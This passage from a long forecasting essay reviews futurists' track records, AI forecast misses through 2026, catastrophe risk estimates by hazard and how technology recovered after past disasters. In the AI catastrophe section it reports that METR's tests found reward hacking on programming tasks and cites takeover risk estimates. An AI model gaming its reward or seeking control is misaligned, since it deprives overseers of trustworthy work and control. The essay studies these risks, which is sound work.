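The scores fell as the predictions reached further ahead. None of these judges gave a separate figure for computing, but some computing predictions failed. All the judges of the 2019 predictions rated five completely false, and all five were about virtual reality or lifelike video calls. One reader of Armstrong's post thought that Kurzweil had done better on software than on hardware or biology, and that several of the 2019 software predictions had come true only just in time.

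Luu blames Kurzweil's habit of assuming that growth will keep accelerating. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year within a decade. By Luu's figures, the annual gain was then about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and it never came close to a full year.

### Automated societies that did not arrive

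Luu also checked the predictions of Jacque Fresco, whose 1969 book *Looking Forward* described the computer-run society that the Venus Project still promotes. Most of the predictions are for dates still to come, and Luu found no accurate ones among those whose dates had passed. Luu also objects that Fresco treats computers as able to solve any imaginable problem.

Engineers made more specific forecasts, with similar results. Baudin (2020) quotes an old Delphi forecast that a central computer would run complete factories by 1985 and that more than half of new machine tools would belong to such systems by 1990. Baudin thinks the forecast puts today's claims about automated factories in perspective.

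Forecasters who were right about a technology's feasibility could still be wrong by decades about its adoption. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) describes the Unimate, an industrial robot that poured a beer on American television in the 1960s. Few American manufacturers bought one, because workers were plentiful and the robot was expensive and unproven. Kay makes the same point about automated grocery stores, which were technically feasible by 1998 but unpopular.

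### Problems with the scores

A score such as 45% depends a lot on who judges the forecasts. Two groups using the same scale gave Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 scores of 42% and 30%. Vague wording leaves judges a lot of room to disagree. Albright's judges disagreed most about items such as new techniques for keeping fit, which could be interpreted in many ways.

The difficulty of the predictions matters just as much. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted these as two predictions, so Kurzweil got credit for predicting little change in local roads. Many of Kurzweil's other predictions depended on the same growth in computing power and would succeed or fail together. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 or 1999 to judge the same items in advance, so there is no way to tell whether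 45% was a good score for lists like these. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concludes that problems like these make it hard to learn much from past forecasting exercises.

The results also depend on whose forecasts people check, because choosing futurists who became famous for being right makes futurists look good. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, tried to avoid this by commissioning a study of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous mainly for their fiction. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of futurists instead and found a poor record throughout. The people Luu rated highly, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 50%, mostly had deep knowledge of their own field, but Luu had picked them from memory, so that comparison is weak.

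Hardly any of this evidence covers 50 years or more. Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* aimed to check at least 400 forecasts, but it counted any that looked ten or more years ahead as long-term. Kahn and Wiener looked 33 years ahead, and Kurzweil's scored predictions looked 10 or 20 years ahead. The closest precedents for a forecast of 2100 made today are a few forecasts from 1964.

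### When AI forecasts were too slow

Recent forecasts about AI, by contrast, have mostly underestimated its progress. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most other forecasters on the panel expected lower scores. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Todd also expected AI to score 23% on a difficult programming test by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year before that.

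Forecasts of AI revenue were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even the *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers had thought very aggressive, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

The largest miss was in pure mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median was about 2054. Todd thinks that AI first solved one in September 2026, and the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Even the later date was less than two years after the survey, so the median estimate of the wait was about 15 times too long. The 2023 survey had implied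 a date of about 2050, so the median had moved later during a year of rapid progress. Todd did no better, giving a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons for having underestimated AI progress. First, progress had sped up in 2024, but it was unclear whether this would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd had misread test scores. If each step of progress doubles the score while it is low, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a system with a low score can be only a few steps from a high one.

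These misses are strong evidence that people underestimated AI at mathematics and programming, but much weaker evidence about everything else. They cover about two years in one industry, and most of them come from a single burst of progress. AI is also easier to train in mathematics and programming because answers there are unusually easy to check. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now.

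### When AI forecasts were too fast

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, AI 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. In July they raised this to about 75%. A year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months at the first rate and 16 at the second. Todd puts the pace at 70% to 90% and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

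The results behind the average varied widely. The scenario predicted that AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research. That speedup was the most important quantity in the scenario, and their group's new forecasts for 2027 also depend on it.

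The forecasters graded themselves, though they published every prediction and result. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raised the February figure from 65% to 75%. By either measure, the scenario was somewhat too fast, but it came much closer to what happened than the survey of more than 1,000 researchers did on mathematics.

### How wide should the range be?

These errors are easiest to compare if we divide the time something took by the time forecasters expected. A machine that could pass IQ tests took more than twice as long as the 1964 panel thought. Fusion power has already taken almost three times as long. The world reached 8 billion people in less than half the expected time, and AI solved a great mathematical problem in about a fifteenth of the expected time.

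A reasonable range for a single technology is therefore at least a factor of three in either direction. This is a judgement from a handful of cases, and the mathematics forecast falls far outside it. Suppose that the range has about two chances in three of containing the true date, and that errors in either direction are equally likely:

| Central forecast | Wait from 2026 | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
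| 2050 | 24 years | 2034 to 2098 |
| 2100 | 74 years | 2051 to 2248 |

With errors this large, a technology whose central date is 2050 has about an 85% chance of existing by 2100, and one whose central date is 2100 has about a 15% chance of existing by 2050.

Experts usually give narrower ranges. In Gordon and Helmer's study, the middle half of the answers typically ran from two-thirds to five-thirds of the median wait. That would be 2042 to 2066 for a median of 2050, and 2075 to 2149 for a median of 2100. But these ranges only measure how much the experts disagreed, and they can all be wrong.

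Kahn and Wiener's list gives some guidance for 2050 because their forecasts reached only nine years further ahead than one made today for 2050. It is fair to give a confident prediction that a technology will exist by then an 80% chance if it extends a long trend in computing or communications, and roughly even odds otherwise. Confident claims that AI will still be unable to do some kind of mental work in 2050 deserve at least as much doubt, given what happened to the mathematics forecast.

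No scored list of forecasts reaches 74 years ahead, so the range for 2100 is based on errors in much shorter forecasts. It also assumes that the technology will arrive eventually. In 1964, the science panel's median date for a direct link between a brain and a computer that would extend human intelligence was 2020, but at least a quarter of its members said it would never happen. A forecast for 2100 should include an explicit probability that the technology never arrives, as well as a range of dates.

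Forecasts were too fast in 1964 and too slow in 2024, but these opposite errors don't make today's forecasts of an AI-dependent society reliable, because such a society needs all its parts at once. If the software and the robots are both forecast for 2050 and instead arrive in 2030 and 2080, the average error is only five years, but the society has to wait until 2080.

The same thing happens even if every forecast is unbiased. Suppose a design needs three technologies, each with a central date of 2050 and independent errors of the size assumed above. The chance that all three exist by 2050 is one in eight, and the median date for the last of them is about 2085. If better AI speeds up work on the other two, the errors are no longer independent and the wait should be shorter.

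Whether a forecast is likely to be too early or too late also depends on the design. Degree (b) needs AI to do mental work, where recent forecasts have underestimated progress, so its range should lean towards earlier dates. Degree (c) also needs robots and much more energy, and forecasts about physical technologies have more often overestimated progress.

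## How likely is a global catastrophe this century?

The designers' forecast excludes a global cataclysm, but they seldom define one. There are at least three possible thresholds:

- Human extinction.
- The death of at least a tenth of humanity, which today means more than 800 million people.
- A halt to advanced industry, such as chip factories and power grids, even if most people survive.

Most published estimates concern extinction or mass death. An AI-dependent society depends more directly on industry, because it cannot run if nobody can make chips or keep the power on. American law comes closer to this concern, defining global catastrophic threats partly by their potential for "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", as quoted in AEI's *Global existential risks*.

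Researchers also disagree about how many deaths make a catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) contrasts two definitions, one requiring 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage and the other requiring the deaths of a tenth of the population. COVID-19 passed the lower threshold, but chip factories kept running throughout.

### The tournament of 2022

The best-known estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or extinction risk in general. They made forecasts, wrote down their reasons, argued in teams and then revised their answers.

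Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked soon enough to pay the most accurate forecasters. Hadshar, writing with the institute, explains that it rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast, and gave prizes for good written arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance that more than a tenth of humanity would die within a five-year period by 2100, and a 1% chance of extinction, defined as a population below 5,000. The median expert put these chances at 20% and 6%.

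The organisers had hoped debate would bring the groups' views closer together, but few people changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they faced no risk of being embarrassed soon by a wrong forecast for 2100. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

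Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gave more ordinary reasons. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject by then. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. If the format was the problem, a livelier debate might still narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

The philosopher Toby Ord gave much higher figures in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord estimated the chance of an "existential catastrophe" by 2120, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, but also a collapse from which people never recover. Hadshar sets the two groups of estimates side by side:

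| Cause | Extinction by 2100, superforecasters | Existential catastrophe by 2120, Ord |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 1% | 17% |

Ord's longer period and broader definition explain only part of the difference. The estimates are close for nuclear war but differ 330-fold for engineered pathogens. People with similar information can evidently disagree much more about a new danger than an old one.

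### Eruptions, asteroids and solar storms

Natural hazards leave physical traces, so estimates of their rates depend less on opinion. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the American government, puts the chance of an eruption in the largest class at 0.0067% a year, or about one every 15,000 years. That comes to 0.5% by 2100. However, the geological record is incomplete, and nobody has observed the global effects of such an eruption.

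Smaller eruptions are much more common. In a 2022 article in *Nature*, Cassidy and Mani used ice cores to estimate a one-in-six chance this century of an eruption about as large as Tambora's in 1815, which ruined harvests in Europe and North America the following year.

The superforecasters gave a 0.05% chance that all non-human causes together would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. If the geological estimate of how often the very largest eruptions happen is right, the superforecasters either underestimated that rate or thought that at most one in ten such eruptions would be that deadly.

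Astronomers can check the crater record against the asteroids they see. Willis and colleagues give three sizes:

| Diameter | Area devastated | Average interval | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | A city | 100 years | 52% |
| 300 metres | A country | 100,000 years | 0.07% |
| 3 kilometres | The world | 10 million years | 0.0007% |

The true risk from the largest asteroids is probably lower still. Astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and none is on course to hit Earth this century.

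Solar storms are the natural hazard that could most easily damage power grids without killing many people directly. The benchmark is the Carrington event of 1859, which gave telegraph operators electric shocks. Instruments have recorded solar storms for less than two centuries, so estimates of how often one this large occurs depend on the curve researchers fit to smaller storms. In 2012 the physicist Pete Riley estimated a 12% chance per decade of a storm as large as the Carrington event. In 2019 Moriña and colleagues used a different statistical method and estimated between 0.46% and 1.88%. Extended to 2100, these estimates range from 3% to 61%, which is hardly more precise than a survey of opinion, even though they are based on physical measurements.

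### An upper limit on natural extinction

Humanity's survival so far gives a limit on all natural causes of extinction together, including ones that nobody has thought of. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of extinction each year is μ, then:

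chance of surviving 200,000 years = (1 − μ)^200,000

If the yearly risk of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had less than one chance in a million of surviving this long, compared with one chance in ten if the risk were 1 in 87,000. The true risk is therefore almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The lower limit would mean less than a 0.09% chance of natural extinction by 2100. Using the roughly two-million-year history of the genus *Homo* lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000 per year.

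The calculation assumes that natural risk is no higher now than in the past, and that the survival record is a fair sample even though only survivors can look back on it. Using the longer history also assumes that earlier human species faced similar dangers. The calculation puts no limit on the risk from nuclear weapons or AI, which are too new. It is also of little use for the third threshold, because advanced industry did not exist for almost all of those 200,000 years.

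### Climate change

Willis and colleagues think 2°C of warming is likely and would be catastrophic for some places but not for the world. They put the chance of warming above 4°C at less than 1%. These figures are based on measurements and climate models, but the estimates of how many people would die depend much more on judgement.

Climate change is unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity within five years, because most of its damage builds up over decades. It could still make other disasters more likely, for example by causing food shortages that lead to war. Ord put the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe by 2120 at 0.1%, the same as for nuclear war.

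### Nuclear war

The historical record is little help in estimating the risk of nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants in the tournament disagreed about what to count. Some counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two nuclear attacks in 77 years. Others put the rate of catastrophes at zero, because neither bombing killed close to a tenth of humanity.

Some forecasters used the "rule of three". If something has not happened in n years, its yearly rate is below 3/n with about 95% confidence. The world has gone 81 years without a nuclear attack:

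3 ÷ 81 = 3.7% a year

At that rate, an attack by 2100 would be about 94% likely, so the long peace doesn't rule out a high risk this century. Estimates for the century range from negligible to more than 80%, according to Willis and colleagues.

Surveys of specialists are therefore the main evidence. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports estimates by 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, while a sample of the American public said 10%.

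These answers fit badly with the tournament's. In 2022 its superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2050. Any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the larger disaster should be less likely. The extra five years are too few to explain the difference. The tournament took place soon after Russia invaded Ukraine and involved different people, which may explain some of it, but the figures are rough in any case.

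An older survey also shows how hard it is to judge the accuracy of such forecasts. The median forecast of 79 security experts in 2005 was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but that outcome had an 80% chance under the median forecast.

The risk can also change quickly. Williams and colleagues found that the median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25%, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. The median expert also thought that six policies, including better crisis communications between nuclear powers, would together halve the risk of nuclear catastrophe. A forecast for 2100 has to average over decades of future decisions like these.

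Much of the disagreement about extinction concerns nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Some tournament participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause one, while others doubted that even a global nuclear war would. This helps explain why the experts' estimate of the chance of mass death was only twice the superforecasters', but their estimate of the chance of extinction was seven times as high.

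### Pandemics

Few recorded natural pandemics approach the threshold. The influenza of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, about 3% of humanity. In 2021, Marani and colleagues used records from four centuries of epidemics to estimate that the yearly chance of an epidemic this severe had varied between 0.3% and 1.9%. At those rates, the chance of another by 2100 would be between 20% and 76%, before accounting for modern medicine or air travel.

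Forecasts of a pandemic several times worse rest on judgement. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that natural pathogens would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 0.8% chance that engineered ones would. They gave these answers in a separate survey after the tournament because the institute's funders worried that debating engineered pathogens could spread dangerous information.

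Willis and colleagues find strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but little evidence about laboratory accidents or deliberate attacks. Even experienced forecasters disagree widely about accidents. Three members of the group Samotsvety (2024) gave probabilities of 10%, 2% and 0.8% for accidental biological and chemical disasters.

### Catastrophe caused by AI

AI has the least historical evidence of any hazard here, and Willis and colleagues give no probability for it. Most of the figures come from surveys:

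| Respondents | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if HLMI is built | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | More than a tenth of humanity dies by 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | The same | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 10% |

The first row comes from the survey by Grace and colleagues that also produced the HLMI dates. The researchers' mean estimate was 9%, and 38% of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Still, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

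The 2026 figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in May and June. "Slow" progress means AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while "rapid" progress means it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. If progress is rapid, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the typical expert attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI.

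Degrees (b) and (c) of dependence both require something close to this rapid progress, though perhaps not by 2030. The experts therefore expect more danger if technology advances fast enough to make these degrees of dependence possible.

The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster at 70%. Panelists most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Failures of these kinds could stop industry without killing a tenth of humanity, although one that did $100 billion in damage would be far too small to stop industry.

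Another survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), collected the views of 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 and reached more alarming results. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summarises one finding as a one-in-five chance that AI will, within five years, gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. This does not contradict the panel's 1% estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030, because gaining a capability is much easier than killing anyone with it.

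Some prominent researchers are far more worried than the typical respondent. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in *My views on “doom”* (2023). In November 2026, according to Forbes Australia's *‘Sock puppets’*, Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano's concern is reward hacking, which METR's tests have already found on programming tasks, though that is still far from a takeover.

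Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists other individual estimates of an AI catastrophe: 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton described giving any such number as "just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

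Sceptics in the tournament, whose arguments Hadshar collects, said that killing a large share of humanity would be extremely difficult, that people would fight back, and that AI could improve defences as well as attacks. They also expected governments to regulate AI, and thought the danger of giving it control of critical systems would be so obvious that nobody would do it. The worried participants replied that people would hand over control because AI would be so much more efficient.

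The designs for an AI-dependent society deliberately put AI in charge of critical systems. A sceptic who doubts a catastrophe mainly because people will keep AI away from power stations and food supplies should therefore be more worried about the Venus Project's society than about ours. Killing so many people would still be difficult in practice, but that is less reassuring when the danger is a long failure of the systems everyone depends on.

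### How far to trust these numbers

Nobody has a track record of forecasting global catastrophes, so the nearest test is how well the same people did on easier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The experts did better on AI. On four tests of AI ability, they gave the actual results an average chance of 25%, compared with 10% from the superforecasters.

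That is some reason to give the AI experts' estimates more weight, because people who underestimate how capable AI will become may also underestimate its dangers. But participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their forecasts of catastrophe, and someone who correctly predicted AI's mathematics scores in 2025 could still be wrong about deaths in 2100.

The wording of a question can affect estimates more than the evidence does. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. An institute staff member, commenting on its announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among experts, who had already formed their views, and superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller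 effect could change an estimate 100-fold.

AI researchers' estimates can have such problems too. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 47% gave more than a 10% chance that advances in AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. When the question covered only cases where people could not control AI, 51% did, even though a narrower event cannot be more likely. The gap could be chance, since it is small and different people answered the two questions, but the extra detail may also have made the danger easier to imagine.

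The forecasts may also reflect who took part. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worried people may also be more willing to spend months discussing catastrophe. The superforecasters may be biased too, because they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

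Forecasters reply that refusing to give numbers does not remove the guesswork. Williams and colleagues recall that American military chiefs gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion a 30% chance of success but described it to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that success was likely. They also cite research in which rounding precise forecasts into broad categories made them less accurate. This is a good reason to publish numerical estimates, though any particular estimate may still be wrong.

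The tournament's estimates of 9% and 20% give a reasonable range for the chance that a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. No comparable survey covers the third threshold, a halt to advanced industry. A disaster could kill that many people but leave most factories standing, or stop the factories but kill far fewer people. It is unclear which is more likely, so the same range is only a first guess for the chance of a halt to industry.

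### The estimates by hazard

The rates from physical and historical records start at the end of 2026 and assume a constant yearly risk. The "judgement" rows, except for climate change, give the chance that more than a tenth of humanity dies within a five-year period. Where a row has figures from two groups of forecasters, the superforecasters' figure comes first.

| Hazard | Basis | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
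|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eruption in the largest class | Physical record | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Asteroid 300 metres wide | Physical record | 0.004% | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| Asteroid 3 kilometres wide | Physical record | 0.00004% | 0.0002% | 0.0007% |
| Solar storm like that of 1859 | Physical record, range of methods | 0.2% to 5% | 1% to 26% | 3% to 61% |
| Pandemic as severe as that of 1918 | Historical record | 1% to 7% | 7% to 37% | 20% to 76% |
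| Natural extinction, any cause | Survival record, probable upper limit | 0.005% | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| Warming above 4°C | Climate models and judgement | No figure | No figure | Below 1% |
| Natural pandemic | Judgement, superforecasters | No figure | No figure | 1% |
| Engineered pandemic | Judgement, superforecasters | No figure | No figure | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | Judgement, superforecasters and experts, 2022 | 0.5% and 1% | 1.8% and 3.4% | 4% and 8% |
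| AI | Judgement, superforecasters and experts, 2022 | 0.01% and 0.35% | 0.7% and 5% | 2.1% and 12% |
| AI, with slow and with rapid progress | Judgement, experts, 2026 | 0.08% and 1% | 1% and 5% | 2% and 10% |
| Any cause | Judgement, superforecasters, 2022 | 0.85% | 3.9% | 9% |
| Any cause | Judgement, experts, 2022 | No figure | No figure | 20% |

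## Would technology recover from a catastrophe?

The acceleration of technological progress since 1500 continued through several terrible disasters, so technology can survive a great deal. But each disaster left large parts of the world unharmed, and none struck a society that needed advanced chips to run its food supply.

### Disasters since 1500

The worst population collapse followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas. Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* that about 60.5 million people lived there before 1492 and that epidemics reduced the population by 90% over the next century. The loss was perhaps a tenth of humanity. Knowledge was lost too. For example, nobody today can fully read khipus, the knotted strings on which the Incas kept records. Yet the collapse hardly shows in the figures for world output,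 because most production was in Asia and Europe.

A catastrophe can set one region back by a century while technology advances elsewhere. By most estimates, the Thirty Years' War (1618–48) killed 30% to 40% of Germany's population. *The Thirty Years' War and the Decline of Urban Germany* (Gierok, 2023) finds that citizens' wealth in a sample of 17 towns fell by 34% on average, largely because armies forced the towns to fund them. The share of Germans living in towns did not return to its 1500 level until about 1760. Powerful guilds and the shift of trade to the Atlantic also held Germany back. In England, output per person grew by about 40% between 1650 and 1700.

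For later disasters there are annual figures. Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, found 152 cases in 36 countries in which output per person fell by at least 10%. The average fall was 21%. Overall, the Second World War did the most damage (the counts below include three more countries, with gaps in their records):

| Period | Crises | Average fall in output per person |
|---|---|---|
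| First World War | 27 | 21% |
| 1920s | 15 | 18% |
| Great Depression | 22 | 22% |
| Second World War | 25 | 36% |

The influenza of 1918–20 may have contributed to some of the crises of the early 1920s. Barro, Ursúa and Weng (2022) estimate in *Macroeconomics of the Great Influenza Pandemic, 1918–1920* that it killed 2.1% of humanity and cut output by 6% in the typical country.

Even so, growth in output per person averaged 1.4% a year from 1914 to 1947, barely below the 1.5% of 1870–1913, and then rose to 2.8%. However, Barro and Ursúa found that the United States was almost the only country to return to its earlier trend. Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2013), in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, estimate that countries later regained only about half of the consumption they had lost. A country whose consumption fell by 22% would then end up about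 11% below its old path, a delay of about six years at 2% growth.

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared Nazi dismissals of scientists with Allied bombing and found that research recovered much faster from the loss of buildings than from the loss of people. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output about four times as much as losing 10% of its facilities. Bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but the damage from the dismissals was still visible in 1980.

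Some equipment is nearly as hard to replace as people. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, studied scientists whose laboratories had fires or other accidents. Those who lost equipment they could buy again recovered within about two years. Those who lost instruments or materials they had developed themselves permanently published less, unless their laboratory was already old and they changed research direction. One scientist said the genetic strains lost in a 2002 fire in California had taken 14 years to develop.

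### Bombed cities and outside help

American bombing in the Second World War destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities. An influential study by Davis and Weinstein (2002), described in Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, found that the typical bombed city regained its old share of the population within 15 years, or within 20 after allowing for how fast each city had grown before the war. If chance events decided the size of cities, the bombed ones should have stayed smaller. Government money for rebuilding explained very little of the recovery.

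Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, find that even Hiroshima's layout recovered within five years of the atomic bomb. They attribute this to the advantages of living and working near other people. In their model, the centre could also have stayed empty, so the recovery depended partly on people expecting others to return.

These studies measure where people lived, which is weak evidence of whether a country could rebuild a complex industry on its own. About 80% of the roughly 300 cities in the Japanese comparison were almost undamaged. Japan also received American aid and could license foreign inventions, as Sony did with the transistor in the 1950s. West German cities recovered much as Japan's did, while East German cities followed a different path, which suggests that recovery depends on institutions and trading partners as well as the amount of damage.

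It is unclear how much outside help mattered. The Marshall Plan gave Western Europe about $13 billion, only a few per cent of its income, so the money alone can't explain the boom that followed. But the undamaged United States also supplied machines, fuel and a market for exports. Every recovery since 1500 has had some undamaged region to draw on, so the record can't show how well the world would recover without one.

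### How technologies disappear

Older collapses show that technologies can vanish when the societies that support them fail. Around 1200 BCE, the palaces of Bronze Age Greece fell. Greeks stopped using Linear B, the script palace clerks used for accounts, and went without writing for roughly 400 years until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet. In *The Fall of Rome* (2005), the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins describes how people in Britain gave up the potter's wheel and building in mortared stone after Roman rule ended. Specialist potters had relied on sales to towns and soldiers. But neither collapse destroyed everything. Ironworking spread after the first, and the eastern half of the Roman Empire kept much of its learning after the second.

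A loss of people could have a similar effect even without a political collapse. The Tasmanians, one of the isolated populations that Kremer compared, may be an example. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) argues that they lost bone tools, warm clothing and perhaps fishing over roughly 8,000 years. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds.

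In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck or experiment, and a larger group is more likely to produce one of those. With N learners, average skill changes in each generation by:

change in skill = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Here α measures how far the typical copy of a skill falls short of the original, and β measures how much copies vary. Skill holds steady when the number of learners, N, equals e^(α/β − 0.577). A fairly easy skill, with α six times β, needs about 230 learners. A skill with α eight times β needs about 1,700, and one with α ten times β needs about 12,400. A population that fell from 15,000 learners to 5,000 would keep the easier skills and slowly lose the hardest.

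The evidence from Tasmania is disputed. Henrich acknowledges that the old fish bones might have come from the stomachs of seals, in which case Tasmanians may have had no fishing skills to lose. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review arguing that Tasmanians went on to make canoes, clothes and other things more complex than the lost bone tools. In its own experiment, paper plane designs improved when people saw one earlier plane, but not when they saw two or four.

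Other critics question the model. According to *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Bentley and O'Brien suggest that the result may depend on assuming that learners copy the most skilled person. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that if people mostly copy their parents, change slows but continues in the same direction. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, find that population matters much less under a different definition of complexity. Field studies conflict too, although Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that among 40 farming and herding groups, the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits.

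The model is plausible, but Tasmania is weak evidence for it. Writing should also reduce such losses, because people can learn from experts who have died, but it doesn't prevent them entirely. In the 2000s, the American nuclear weapons agency found that it could no longer make a material code-named Fogbank, which it had produced in the 1980s. It had kept few records, and nearly all the staff who knew the process had left. Even in a rich country at peace, relearning the process took years and tens of millions of dollars.

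### What an advanced chip depends on

Advanced chips are especially vulnerable because only a few places make them and each factory relies on thousands of others. In 2019 Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips, according to a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. TSMC has since opened a factory in Arizona, and Intel and Samsung also make advanced chips, but Taiwan still dominates production.

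The chain behind a Taiwanese chip runs through many countries:

- **Lithography machines.** Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. A laser makes this light by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. The laser and the mirrors come from Germany, and ASML has about 5,000 suppliers altogether.
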